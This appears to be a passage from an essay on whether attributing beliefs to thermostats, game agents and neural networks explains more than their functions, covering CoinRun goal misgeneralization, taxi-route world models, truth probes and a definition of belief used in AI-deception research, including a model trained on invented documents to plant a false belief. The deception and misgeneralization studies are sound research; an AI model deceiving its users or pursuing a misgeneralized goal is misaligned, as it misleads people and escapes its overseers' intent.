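| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Almost 0 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 99.9% |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Over 99.9% |
| Makes 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | 8% |

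The fourth row shows that a system can make many poor moves and still fit the agent models better than the device models. The last row shows the limits of the comparison, because neither family explains random moves and the device models only fit slightly less badly. Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case, because "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

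The experiment supports attributing goals more than it supports attributing beliefs. The general theory allows an agent to have an imperfect model of its surroundings, but in the grid the agent models calculate the best route from the actual map. The triangle's supposed beliefs about the walls therefore always match the walls, and we could replace those beliefs with the map, in line with the redundancy argument. To test whether beliefs add anything to the explanation, we would have to move a wall while it was out of the triangle's sight, as the chocolate is moved in Maxi's test, and compare a model that uses the new map with one that uses the old map.

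The result also depends on which device models the observer allows. If the models include every possible computer program, weighted by length, then describing an agent as a device takes more length than describing it as an agent, but the difference is at most the length of one fixed program that turns goals into actions. The agent description therefore has a real but limited advantage.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, raised a more basic difficulty. They proved that for any system whose responses are fixed by its history, some combination of goal and beliefs makes its behaviour the uniquely best choice. We can construct one by saying that the system believes it will lose all chance of success if it does anything else. This works for a thermostat or a coin machine, so we can't distinguish agents from other things by whether they behave rationally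 for *some* goal.

A test that penalises long descriptions can resist this trick, because the contrived belief must list all the system's responses, so it is no shorter than the device description. McGregor and colleagues doubt that anyone would find such a belief useful, but acknowledge that their framework doesn't yet measure which attributions are better. The framework also can't distinguish the belief that a jar holds seven biscuits from the belief that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. For the same reason, it couldn't distinguish Ruth's belief that 17 is prime from a belief in any other necessary truth.

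### Reading a machine's states as beliefs

Another approach is to examine what happens inside the machine. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) define an *interpretation map* as a function that assigns to each inner state a probability distribution over some hidden feature of the world. They treat this distribution as the machine's belief. The map is consistent if, whenever an input moves the machine to a new state, the map assigns that state the belief that Bayes' theorem yields from the old belief and the input.

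One of their examples is a machine that stores only how many more inputs of one kind than of another it has received. A car-park counter that goes up when a car enters and down when one leaves is such a machine. Suppose that we interpret it as trying to find out which of two coins someone is tossing, one that lands heads 60% of the time and one that does so 40% of the time. Each car that enters counts as heads and each that leaves as tails. If the counter starts at zero with the coins equally likely, then at *d* the odds in favour of the first coin are

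(0.6/0.4)^d = 1.5^d.

When the counter is at 3, the odds are about 3.4 to 1. One more car moves the counter to 4 and the odds to about 5.1 to 1, as Bayes' theorem requires. The interpretation is consistent, although nobody is tossing a coin. It would be just as consistent with coins that land heads 90% and 10% of the time, which would make the odds 9^d and attribute far more confidence to the counter.

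Virgo and colleagues chose this flexibility to allow for beliefs that are consistent but wrong, so their definition ignores the machine's real surroundings. They stress that the inner workings alone can't show which of several consistent interpretations is correct, but leave open that a designer's intentions or natural selection might, which is Dennett's answer for the two-bitser. Their definition still constrains interpretation, since a machine with finitely many states has only trivial interpretations if any input could move it from any state to any other. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo 2022) extends the approach to actions and goals, counting a system as a rational agent if its inner workings are consistent with its having beliefs and acting optimally on them.

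More recent work returns to regulators such as thermostats and governors. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby claimed that nothing can regulate a system well without being a model of it, which is hard to reconcile with the many simple robots that do their jobs with no apparent model. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri and colleagues, 2025) connected interpretation maps with a similar principle in control theory, but had to assume that the regulator can observe everything about what it controls. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) dropped that assumption and proved that whenever a system keeps conditions within certain limits, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. Here a belief is a set of possibilities instead of a probability distribution.

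A thermostat shows why such beliefs are so easy to find. Suppose it turns the heating off at 23°C and on at 20°C, and the room warms by one degree a minute with the heating on and cools by one degree a minute with it off. Once the cycle has started, the heating is on only when the room is at 20, 21 or 22 degrees, and off only when the room is at 21, 22 or 23. An observer can therefore read "on" as the belief that the room is between 20 and 22 degrees, and "off" as the belief that it is between 21 and 23. Both beliefs are true every time, because the observer derived their contents from the temperatures that accompany each state. Anyone who knows enough to attribute these safe contents already knows the functional facts from which they came.

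The belief may also be trivial. In a polar hut where it is always freezing outside, a heater with no sensor or switch could keep the hut comfortable by running all the time. The heater has only one state, so an observer can credit it only with the unchanging belief that the weather is of a kind in which constant heating works. Virgo and colleagues (2025) treat the apparently model-free robots this way, and accept that such beliefs depend on how an observer chooses to interpret the system.

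### Acting otherwise if it were not so

A definition that Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed in 2023 is more demanding, because it asks what a system would do if its supposed belief were false. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, state it as follows. An agent believes that p if

1. it acts as though it had observed that p is true, and
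2. it would have acted differently if it had observed that p is false.

The belief is false if both conditions hold and p is false. Their example is a game between a signaller, which is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and a target, which wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller chooses to defend or retreat, and the target sees the choice but not the strength. The signaller gets 2 for avoiding an attack and 1 for making the move that suits its strength (defending if strong, retreating if weak). A weak signaller gets only 1 if it retreats, because it is then attacked, but 2 if it defends, so the signaller always defends. The target attacks only if it sees a retreat.

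When a weak signaller defends, the target holds back, as it would have if it had observed strength. It would have attacked if it had observed weakness. The target therefore falsely believes that the signaller is strong.

Now apply the definition to two heaters in the polar hut, with p as "it is freezing outside". The heater without a sensor acts exactly as it should if p is true. But it would also run if p were false, so it fails the second condition and, on this definition, does not believe that it is freezing. The other heater has an outdoor sensor that would switch it off in a thaw. No thaw ever comes, so both heaters run all the time and neither is ever wrong. Yet only the one with the sensor meets both conditions. (Strictly, the definition covers only agents, which Sahbane and colleagues understand as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects. Neither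 heater would do that, so we have to relax this requirement to apply the definition to them at all.)

The weather is the same for both heaters, so it can't explain why only one of them would stop in a thaw. Attributing the belief to that heater therefore adds something to the facts about the weather, even though the belief has never been false. But it adds nothing to the functional facts, because on this definition the attribution means only that the heater runs when it registers frost and would stop if it registered a thaw. The definition also excludes Ruth's belief that 17 is prime, because it applies only to statements about variables that can take different values, and nobody can observe that 17 is not prime.

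Other results are harder to accept. The signaller observes its own strength but defends whether it is strong or weak, so it fails the second condition and has no belief about its strength, even just after observing that it is weak. McCarthy, criticising behavioural definitions in general, gives a human example in which he thinks you are thick-headed but is too polite to say so. If his manners are perfect, he treats you as he would if he thought you were clever, so under the definition he has no belief about your intelligence.

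*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses the definition to decide which research counts as research on deception, and treats its lack of claims about inner states as an advantage. Anyone can apply the definition by changing a system's inputs and watching whether its behaviour changes. But if we watched only how the polite host treats you, we would miss a belief that he might reveal to someone else. With the heater that has no sensor, we can look beyond behaviour by opening the casing and seeing that nothing inside changes with the weather.

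## Regularities that never fail during a model's training

We can open a heater's casing and find out what each part does because someone designed the parts, but nobody designs the parts of a neural network. A network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which engineers set by training. A program runs the network on a set of examples, measures its error, changes each parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. If some condition holds in every example, two settings of the parameters that differ only in what the network would do if the condition failed have the same error. Which one training produces therefore depends on the network's inductive bias, its tendency to generalise in some ways rather than others.

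### A coin that was always on the right

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Only the coin earns a reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a network, or "agent", to play the game with the coin always next to the right-hand wall. The agent learned to reach the coin reliably. We could say that it wanted the coin and believed it was at the right, or just that it wanted to go right. Both explanations predict the same moves in every training level.

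The researchers then put the coin in random places, and the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level. In a further test, they made the end wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through every time.

| Explanation of the agent's play | Coin in the middle of the level | End wall that lets the character through |
|---|---|---|
| It wants the coin and believes the coin is wherever the screen shows it | Goes to the coin | Goes through only if the coin is beyond it |
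| It wants the coin and believes the coin is beside the wall, whatever the screen shows | Runs past | Stops at the wall |
| It wants to reach the wall | Runs past | Stops at the wall |
| It wants to go right | Runs past | Goes through |
| *What happened* | *Usually ran past* | *Went through every time* |

"It wants to go right" is the only desire that fits both results by itself. We could instead say that the agent wants the coin and believes that the coin is always further to the right. This also fits, but only because nothing on the screen ever affects the supposed belief. We could replace the coin with a banana in both the desire and the belief and predict the same moves. The belief is false in most of the test levels, yet it explains nothing that the tendency to go right doesn't. According to the redundancy argument, a belief must be capable of being false to explain anything, but this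 case shows that being capable of being false is not enough.

The agent may not have been completely indifferent to the coin. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. But the trained agent also ran straight past coins, and it might have done better than the baseline only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

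It is also unclear which part of the agent would have the belief. The training method produces an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and that a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. When the character could pass through the wall, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor kept going. "It believes that the reward is at the wall" therefore fits the critic but mispredicts the agent's behavior.

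Langosco and colleagues describe the failure as pursuit of the wrong goal. Their formal definition, adapted from Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices, allows for many possible goals but no false beliefs. It would therefore give the same description of an agent that wanted the coin but was wrong about its location.

When the coin was in a random place in just 2% of training levels, breaking the regularity, agents were much better at pursuing it wherever it was. If an agent that ignores the coin still bumps into it in about 55% of those levels, it misses the reward in fewer than one in every hundred training levels, yet that small loss was enough to change what the agents learned.

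These were different agents, however, so their success doesn't show that the original agent could have corrected itself. Its parameters were fixed after training, so no number of missed coins would have changed them. In this respect it was more like an animal in an evolutionary trap than like the people in the touch experiment, who revised their assumption about light after it had misled them.

An agent doesn't always rely on a regularity that held throughout its training. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained on levels where the coin was always somewhere in the rightmost 20% could later find it anywhere in the level, so their success did not depend on that regularity. We can't determine from the training data alone which regularities an agent relies on, so we have to test the agent.

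### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, ran such tests on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Each training example was a taxi route through Manhattan, written as a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" and "east". The networks learned to predict the next direction. The examples never included the map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network learned from shortest routes and another from random ones.

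| Test | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% chance of a detour at each turn | 69% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% chance | 8% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 75% chance | 0% | 74% |

In the first network's training data, the taxi was always on a shortest route to its destination. A detour broke this regularity. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, only 69% of the network's routes were valid. The training routes averaged just under 40 turns, so about two-thirds of the rides would have had no detour at that rate. A single detour therefore seems usually to have been enough to make a route invalid. "It knows its way around Manhattan" would have predicted the network's performance very well on ordinary rides but very badly after detours.

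Vafa and colleagues thought that even the network trained on random routes was far from having learned the map. The map they pieced together from the routes it produced had some streets with physically impossible directions. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined that network's internal activations and reached a different conclusion. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the activations at least 90% of the time that the taxi was there. For the network trained on shortest routes, this was true of only 12.7% of intersections.

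They also tested whether the network used this information. They replaced the activation pattern for the taxi's intersection with the pattern for a different intersection, where both were one move from the destination. In 93% of 200 tests, the network then chose the move that would have reached the destination from the *other* intersection. It never chose that move without the edit, and it chose it 8% of the time when given patterns for random intersections. The network therefore responds to where its inner state places the taxi, even if the taxi is somewhere else. This is a real version of our imagined crab experiment, in which someone turns on S while the tide is out.

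It also made such mistakes without interference, mainly late in long rides. In about a quarter of the illegal turns, the pattern for the true position had weakened and the pattern for a wrong intersection had become the strongest. A turn that was legal at the wrong intersection could then be illegal where the taxi was. When Beckmann and colleagues reinforced the pattern for the correct position after each move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

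Saying that the network mistook one corner for another explains why it made a particular illegal turn. We could instead say that pattern 312 was active and that it promotes left turns, but explaining the network's turns this way would require a separate statement for each of more than four thousand patterns. We could avoid this by adding that each pattern corresponds to an intersection and promotes the turns that are legal there, but that is very close to saying what the patterns represent. The addition can still count as a functional fact, but only because the functional description now pairs inner states with places, as an attribution of content does.

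The streets were the same in every training example, just as gravity is always the same for the gull, but the position changed at every turn. A network with an accurate map can still make an illegal turn if it gets its position wrong. This is why Beckmann and colleagues object to judging the map from the routes alone.

### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million sequences of planets orbiting suns, in which Newton's law of gravitation never failed. They trained a transformer on these sequences to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would be perfect.

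They then trained the network further on examples of the gravitational force on a planet, to see whether it would work out the rest. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers used a program to search for a formula that fitted the network's answers, and for five samples of solar systems it found five different formulas. One was

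F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)),

which leaves out the distance altogether. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, relative velocities and relative positions, the same program found Newton's law every time.

The network didn't need the law to predict orbits, which Kepler had also described accurately without it. Attributing a belief in Newton's law to the network would therefore explain its success no better than the orbits do, and would wrongly predict that it could use the law for something else. The test is limited, though, because further training changes a network, so the results show what it readily learns next, which may differ from what it was using before. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) investigates why gravitational forces didn't emerge inside the network.

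Vafa and colleagues took networks that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and trained them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong but still allowed the right set of legal moves. The networks seem to have learned enough about the board to predict the next move and little more. Beckmann and colleagues found a milder form of this in the taxi network, which had similar patterns for intersections with the same legal turns but could still tell them apart.

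### What a capable agent must contain

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent with broad enough abilities can't avoid learning how its environment works. They assume the following:

- The environment has finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between states never change.
- The agent can observe the current state completely and has at least two possible actions.
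- We can give the agent goals made up of as many as n steps, and its chance of achieving each one is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

Let P be the probability that a certain action leads from one state to another. From the agent's choices alone, we can then calculate an estimate, P̂, that satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For example, if P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for goals of 50 steps and about 0.02 for goals of 1,000 steps.

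The proof gives the agent choices between two incompatible goals. Suppose pulling a lever sometimes turns on a light. We ask a robot to choose between making the light come on more than 30 times in 100 pulls and 30 times or fewer. A capable robot will start on whichever goal it is more likely to achieve. By changing 30 to other numbers and seeing where the robot switches goals, we can roughly estimate how often the lever works.

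The theorem is consistent with the results on taxis and planets. The network trained on shortest routes couldn't reliably reach its destination after a detour, so it lacked the required competence. The network that predicted orbits pursued no goals, and the CoinRun agent had only one task. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can be perfect at goals that concern only the next state even if its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities.

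The theorem gives less support to belief attributions than its title may suggest. An agent's choices are functional facts, and we can calculate the model from them. Richens and colleagues say they have not shown what the agent knows or that it uses the model, for instance to plan. The calculation also recovers the *true* probabilities to within the stated error, so a highly competent agent could not turn out to be badly wrong about them. They offer a variant that could recover mistaken views, in which the agent acts competently relative to its own model of the world, but this variant assumes that the agent has such a model.

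### Belief states in transformers

Many systems can't observe everything that affects their performance. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proved that such systems need something like beliefs to perform well, in the form of a memory that tracks what they can't observe. Researchers who study transformers define this kind of belief precisely.

Imagine a machine that tosses a fair coin to choose between two hidden states, A and B, and then stays in that state. In A it prints *x* 80% of the time, and in B it prints *x* 20% of the time. Otherwise it prints *y*. If the first two symbols are both *x*, the probability that the machine is in A is

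(0.5 × 0.8²) / (0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2²) = 0.32 / 0.34 ≈ 0.94.

The probability that the next symbol is *x* is then 0.94 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.2 ≈ 0.76.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, define a belief state as a probability distribution over the hidden states, given the symbols so far. If the hidden state can change as the machine prints, the new belief state after a symbol *x* is

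η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**).

Here η is the list of old probabilities. T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table that gives, for each pair of hidden states, the probability that the machine prints *x* and moves from the first to the second. The **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator adds up the new values, and dividing by it makes them sum to one.

Whether a belief state can be false depends on which content we attribute to it. If we ran our machine 1,000 times, we would expect to see *xx* at the start of 320 runs in state A and 20 runs in state B. In those 20 runs, an ideal observer would still give A a probability of 0.94, and would have made no mistake. "The machine is in A" is false in the 20 runs, but "on this evidence, the probability of A is 0.94" is true in all 340. The second content resembles a safe one, because the hidden state can't make it false. Unlike the frog's "fly or pellet", however, it leaves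 room for miscalculation. A network that gave A a probability of only 0.8 after *xx* would be wrong about the evidence in all 340 runs.

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on symbols from processes of this kind. For one process with three hidden states, the possible belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. The researchers recovered this pattern from 64 activations in the network's final layer using linear regression, which only weights and adds the activations. When they shuffled which belief state went with which sequence, the pattern disappeared.

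In another process, different belief states often give the same probabilities for the next symbol but different ones for later symbols. Distances between the network's states matched distances between belief states closely (R² = 0.95), and distances between next-symbol predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). So the network was keeping information that was useful only for predicting later symbols.

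A network might also predict well from just the last few symbols. Suppose our machine prints *yyyyyxx*. Someone who considers only the last two symbols gives A a probability of 0.94, while someone who considers all seven gives it about 0.015. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) uses such short-memory predictors as a baseline for language models. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a network trained on more realistic text, whose belief states were a noisier version of an ideal observer's.

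### Whether "belief" says more than "sufficient statistic"

A sufficient statistic is a summary of the data that leaves out nothing useful for a given purpose. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) describes the object its experiments track as the "minimal sufficient statistic of the past for predicting the future", and notes that researchers have arrived at it independently several times. For our machine, one such statistic is *d*, the number of *x*'s minus the number of *y*'s. The odds in favour of A are 4^*d* to 1, so someone who knows only *d* can predict the next symbol as well as someone who knows the probability of A.

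The car-park counter also stored a difference, and we could interpret it as either confident or hesitant about a coin that nobody was tossing. A trained network is less open to arbitrary interpretation because it makes predictions. If it gives the next *x* a probability of 0.76 after *xx*, we can't interpret it as treating the machine's percentages as 90 and 10, because it would then have given 0.89.

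Calling the state a belief adds one claim by specifying what the state is about. "The network believes that the machine is probably in A" refers to a hidden state, whereas *d* only summarises symbols. But Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many hidden processes can produce the same symbols with the same probabilities, and they choose the smallest one to define the belief states. A network that has received only symbols could therefore have the same inner states whether or not the machine contains anything like A and B.

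In a blog post on whether language models have beliefs, Wilder proposes that a belief should summarise everything an agent knows about some unknown fact, so that once we know the belief, knowing the fact as well doesn't help us predict what the agent will do. Priya met this condition when she picked up her umbrella. A network that gives *x* a probability of 0.76 after *xx*, whether the machine is in A or B, meets it too. But so does a device that stores only *d*, so we can't use the condition to tell whether a summary is also a belief. Wilder adds that a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs, and that we also need a standard for what a rational agent ought to believe.

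Experimenters can test whether a network uses its belief state. If our network does, replacing the state that follows *xx* with the one that follows *yy* should lower its probability for *x* from 0.76 to 0.24. Shai and colleagues found the belief states but did not test whether the networks used them to update. *Beliefs in feedback* includes an experiment that patches beliefs in this way, and *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) works out what a network should predict after an experimenter forces it into a given hidden state.

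Successfully replacing the state would show that it affects the prediction, but thirst also affects what a rat does, and thirst is not a belief. Calling the state a belief would explain more if it guided several activities, such as betting on the machine's next symbol, answering questions about the machine and deciding whether to have it repaired. A network that only predicts the next symbol does none of these, and I see nothing that calling its state a "belief" would let us predict beyond what "sufficient statistic" already does.

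### Assumptions that no training can revise

Engineers also build some regularities into a network before training starts. A convolutional network, a common design for images, applies the same small filter at every position, so if the image moves one pixel to the left, the filter's responses do too. This is called translation equivariance. According to *Imaging with Equivariant Deep Learning* (2022), convolutional networks have it by construction unless they use max pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each region. Translation *invariance*, a stronger property, means that the network gives the same answer wherever the object is.

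If a network applies a dot-detecting filter everywhere in an image and then averages the responses, the average is the same for a dot on the left as for a dot on the right, ignoring effects at the edges of the image. Training this network to say which side the dot is on will never make it do better than guessing, because no setting of its parameters gives different answers for the two sides. No number of exceptions during training would change this, whereas a few were enough to change what CoinRun agents learned.

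Real image networks are usually less rigid. Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, tested a wide variety of them and found that only one, DenseNet-121, was invariant by design. The others could all learn to ignore position, but further training could disrupt this. *Learning Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020) says that people commonly believe these networks are invariant because they confuse invariance with equivariance. It adds that the networks can lose even perfect equivariance if their filters skip positions.

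Saying that a network "assumes that position doesn't matter" is therefore informative if the network has learned to ignore position, since another network of the same design may not have learned this, and the first may later unlearn it. Saying it of the averaging network adds nothing to the fact that the network averages. The assumption is wrong when the task is to tell left from right, but we can predict that failure from the averaging alone.

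A built-in assumption can also make a network look as if it has discovered something. Vafa and colleagues mention a different kind of network that did recover the law of gravitation from data on orbits, after researchers had built Newton's laws of motion into its design. No data could have made the network depart from those laws of motion, so its agreement with them is evidence of what its designers believed.

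## Attributing beliefs to language models

Language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often produce false statements. The redundancy argument as it stands doesn't apply to them, because it covers only states that never occur when their content is false. But a false statement doesn't prove that the model has a false belief. Engineers train a language model to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a prediction can be accurate even if the text is false.

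In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 40,000 invented documents in which bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. If we ask this model for the right temperature and it answers "450°F", the answer is wrong about cakes but accurately predicts how such a document would continue. This raises the question of whether the model's inner state is about ovens or only about sentences about ovens.

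The possibility of error can't settle whether belief attributions explain anything beyond the functional facts, because a model can also mispredict text. We have to ask what a belief attribution would lead us to expect that a description of the model's training would not.

### Predicting words and tracking truth

In 2022 Murray Shanahan argued against crediting these models with beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, quote his argument, which is roughly as follows:

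1. A "bare-bones" language model only models which words are likely to follow which others.
2. The mechanisms that it uses to do this can't be sensitive to whether the words are true.
3. Belief in the fullest sense requires a capacity to distinguish truth from falsehood.
4. So a bare-bones model has no beliefs in that sense.

Shanahan accepts that a model may contain knowledge, as an encyclopedia does. But he considers it a figure of speech to say that Wikipedia "knows" that Burundi is south of Rwanda.

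Levinstein and Herrmann reply that step 2 doesn't follow from step 1, because what engineers train a system to achieve doesn't determine how the system achieves it. Their later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein 2024), compares training with evolution, which favours reproduction rather than truth but has still produced people who track the truth about some things. If a model has to continue the sentence "The train left at 9:40 and took 35 minutes, so it arrived at", working out the arrival time is a good way to predict the next words. The taxi network, trained only to predict directions, likewise kept track of where the taxi was.

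This reply shows that a text predictor could track truth, but it doesn't show that any particular model does. Text prediction also sometimes rewards falsehood. If most writers repeat a popular misconception, a model that predicts them well will repeat it too, whatever else it represents.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, doubt that a model's states are beliefs just because they represent the world. People also represent the world when they imagine things. A cook can imagine that he is the head chef of a French restaurant without making a mistake, but if he falsely believes it, his belief is defective, even if it makes him more confident in the kitchen. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that the standard of correctness for belief is truth. The inner states of a model that has learned only to predict text have a different standard, which is whether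 they help to predict the text, and a false but simple picture of the world might help most.

Hofweber and colleagues think that further training can change the standard. After the first stage of training, developers usually "fine-tune" a model, for instance by having people rate its answers and adjusting it to earn higher ratings. If the raters reward truthfulness, this training selects inner states partly because they help the model to be truthful, and truth can then become part of those states' standard of correctness. On this view, ChatGPT may have beliefs even though the model its developers started from had none.

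But raters can reward only what they take to be true, so someone could argue that the new standard is the raters' approval. The proposal also makes belief depend on a model's history. This raises the same difficulty as the example of the crabs in the tank, because two models with identical parameters would give the same answers even if they were trained differently.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) raises a more sweeping objection. It argues that a model's outputs would have literal meanings only if the model had certain intentions, which models can't plausibly have. If this is right, the output "450°F" isn't a false statement, although a reader may take it for one. But the argument is only about outputs. Most of the theories on which the frog's state has content don't require the frog to intend to communicate anything, so a model's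 inner states might have content even if its outputs did not.

### Criteria for belief

In 2023 Harding proposed three conditions that a pattern of activations must meet to represent a property, which Levinstein and Herrmann apply to the property of being true:

- **Information.** The pattern carries information about the property.
- **Use.** The system uses the pattern to accomplish its task.
- **Misrepresentation.** The pattern can misrepresent the property.

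Levinstein and Herrmann explain the second condition with an investor whose uncle is a terrible forecaster. If the uncle is right about share prices 10% of the time, the investor can be right 90% of the time by predicting the opposite. The investor's forecasts depend entirely on information from the uncle, but they are not the uncle's beliefs, because the uncle buys shares according to his own forecasts. Similarly, a researcher may extract accurate verdicts from a model's activations even though those verdicts play no part in what the model does. *Abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* describes a possible case. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has a clear representation of whether a question can be answered, but this representation is separate from the model's tendency to decline. If we said that the model knew a question had no answer, we might wrongly expect it to decline.

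Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed four requirements, which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy.** The representation is reasonably accurate on questions about which we expect the model to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence.** It is nearly consistent, gives the same verdict on rewordings of a claim, and covers combinations such as "p and q" and "not p".
- **Uniformity.** It takes the same form for different subjects, so that one method of decoding works for cities and for numbers.
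- **Use.** It guides what the model does.

The table shows which of these criteria rule out a state that can never be false.

| Criterion | Proposed by | Can an infallible state meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Harding | Yes |
| Use | Harding; Herrmann and Levinstein | Yes |
| Misrepresentation | Harding | No |
| Accuracy | Herrmann and Levinstein | Yes |
| Coherence | Herrmann and Levinstein | Yes |
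| Uniformity | Herrmann and Levinstein | Yes |
| Truth as the standard of correctness | Hofweber and colleagues | Yes |

If truth is a standard for belief, a false belief would be defective, but it doesn't follow that every belief could be false. Only Harding's third condition requires possible error, and it applies to the pattern for truth in general rather than to each belief. A model that marked "17 is not prime" as true would misrepresent that sentence, so the pattern can meet the condition even though the belief that 17 is prime could never be false.

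A representation can be both accurate and capable of error, as when it is right about 95 of 100 simple facts. Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because true beliefs should help explain why a model performs well. The possibility of error matters because, if a model never missed a fact or got one wrong, we could consult the facts instead of its beliefs, as with the crab.

The two demands conflict when researchers look for beliefs. Suppose a model is mistaken about 10 of 100 statements. A probe that reads the model's beliefs perfectly will agree with the truth 90 times. Another probe might find a pattern that the model never uses but that agrees with the truth 95 times. A researcher who picks the more accurate probe will pick the wrong one and miss the model's false beliefs, which are the ones an explanation can't replace with the facts.

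Herrmann and Levinstein therefore test accuracy only where they expect a model to be right, and leave systematically false beliefs for later. They compare this to Davidson's principle of charity, since an interpreter of an unknown language also starts with obvious matters, such as whether it is raining. They considered requiring *reasonable* beliefs instead of accurate ones, because someone who controls a model's training can train it on falsehoods. They judged that reasonableness is harder to test and explains success less well, but they allow that it may suit models trained on specially written text. The model that learned from invented documents about cakes is one of these.

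### Probes that stumble over "not"

A probe for truth predicts whether a sentence is true using only a model's activations for that sentence. Azaria and Mitchell trained such probes on 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the method for Meta's LLaMA 30b. When they trained probes on the other subjects and tested them on scientific facts, the probes were right more than 80% of the time.

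They then tested the probes on negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of these sentences were true, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. They first tested probes trained without any negated sentences, and then probes also trained on the original facts and on negated statements about companies.

| Layer of the model | Original facts | Negated facts, no negations in training | Negated facts, some negations in training |
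|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Fourth from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Eighth from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

A probe that ignored "not" would get nearly all its previously correct classifications wrong and score about 18%. These probes evidently responded to "not", but incorrectly.

Anyone who believes that the earth orbits the sun should reject the claim that it doesn't. So if we say that a probe has found a model's beliefs, we predict that its verdicts will reverse when someone adds "not" to a sentence. We couldn't predict this just from knowing that the probe sorts one collection of sentences correctly. The prediction failed for the probes used on LLaMA. This is evidence that the probes had not found beliefs, but not that LLaMA had none, since it might have represented truth in a way the probes missed.

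Burns and colleagues had tried to find beliefs without telling the probe which sentences were true. Their method uses pairs consisting of a sentence and its negation. If the probe gives these the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, training reduces

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to one, and the second penalises probabilities close to 0.5. A probe that gives 0.99 to every sentence without "not" and 0.01 to every sentence with it scores zero on the first term and 0.0001 on the second, even though its outputs don't depend on whether the sentences are true. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did almost exactly this. In the fourth layer from the end, they gave sentences without "not" an average of 0.990 and negated sentences an average of 0.012, and they were right only 56.8% of the time. Burns and colleagues had adjusted the activations to hide which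 sentences contained a negation, but the same adjustment did not stop these probes from relying on it.

More varied training sentences would help, but Levinstein and Herrmann doubt this would be enough. Researchers can train and test probes only on claims whose truth they know. On such claims, "true" nearly always coincides with "true and commonly believed" or "accepted by scientists", so a probe may pick out any of these properties.

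According to Herrmann and Levinstein, those 2023 results prompted other researchers to look for representations of truth that hold up across negation and other logical combinations. But in 2025 tests on 16 open models, common probing methods still found no reliable direction for truth that carried over to new settings, and they sometimes did worse than asking the model. The models also had a third kind of signal, distinct from those for "true" and "false".

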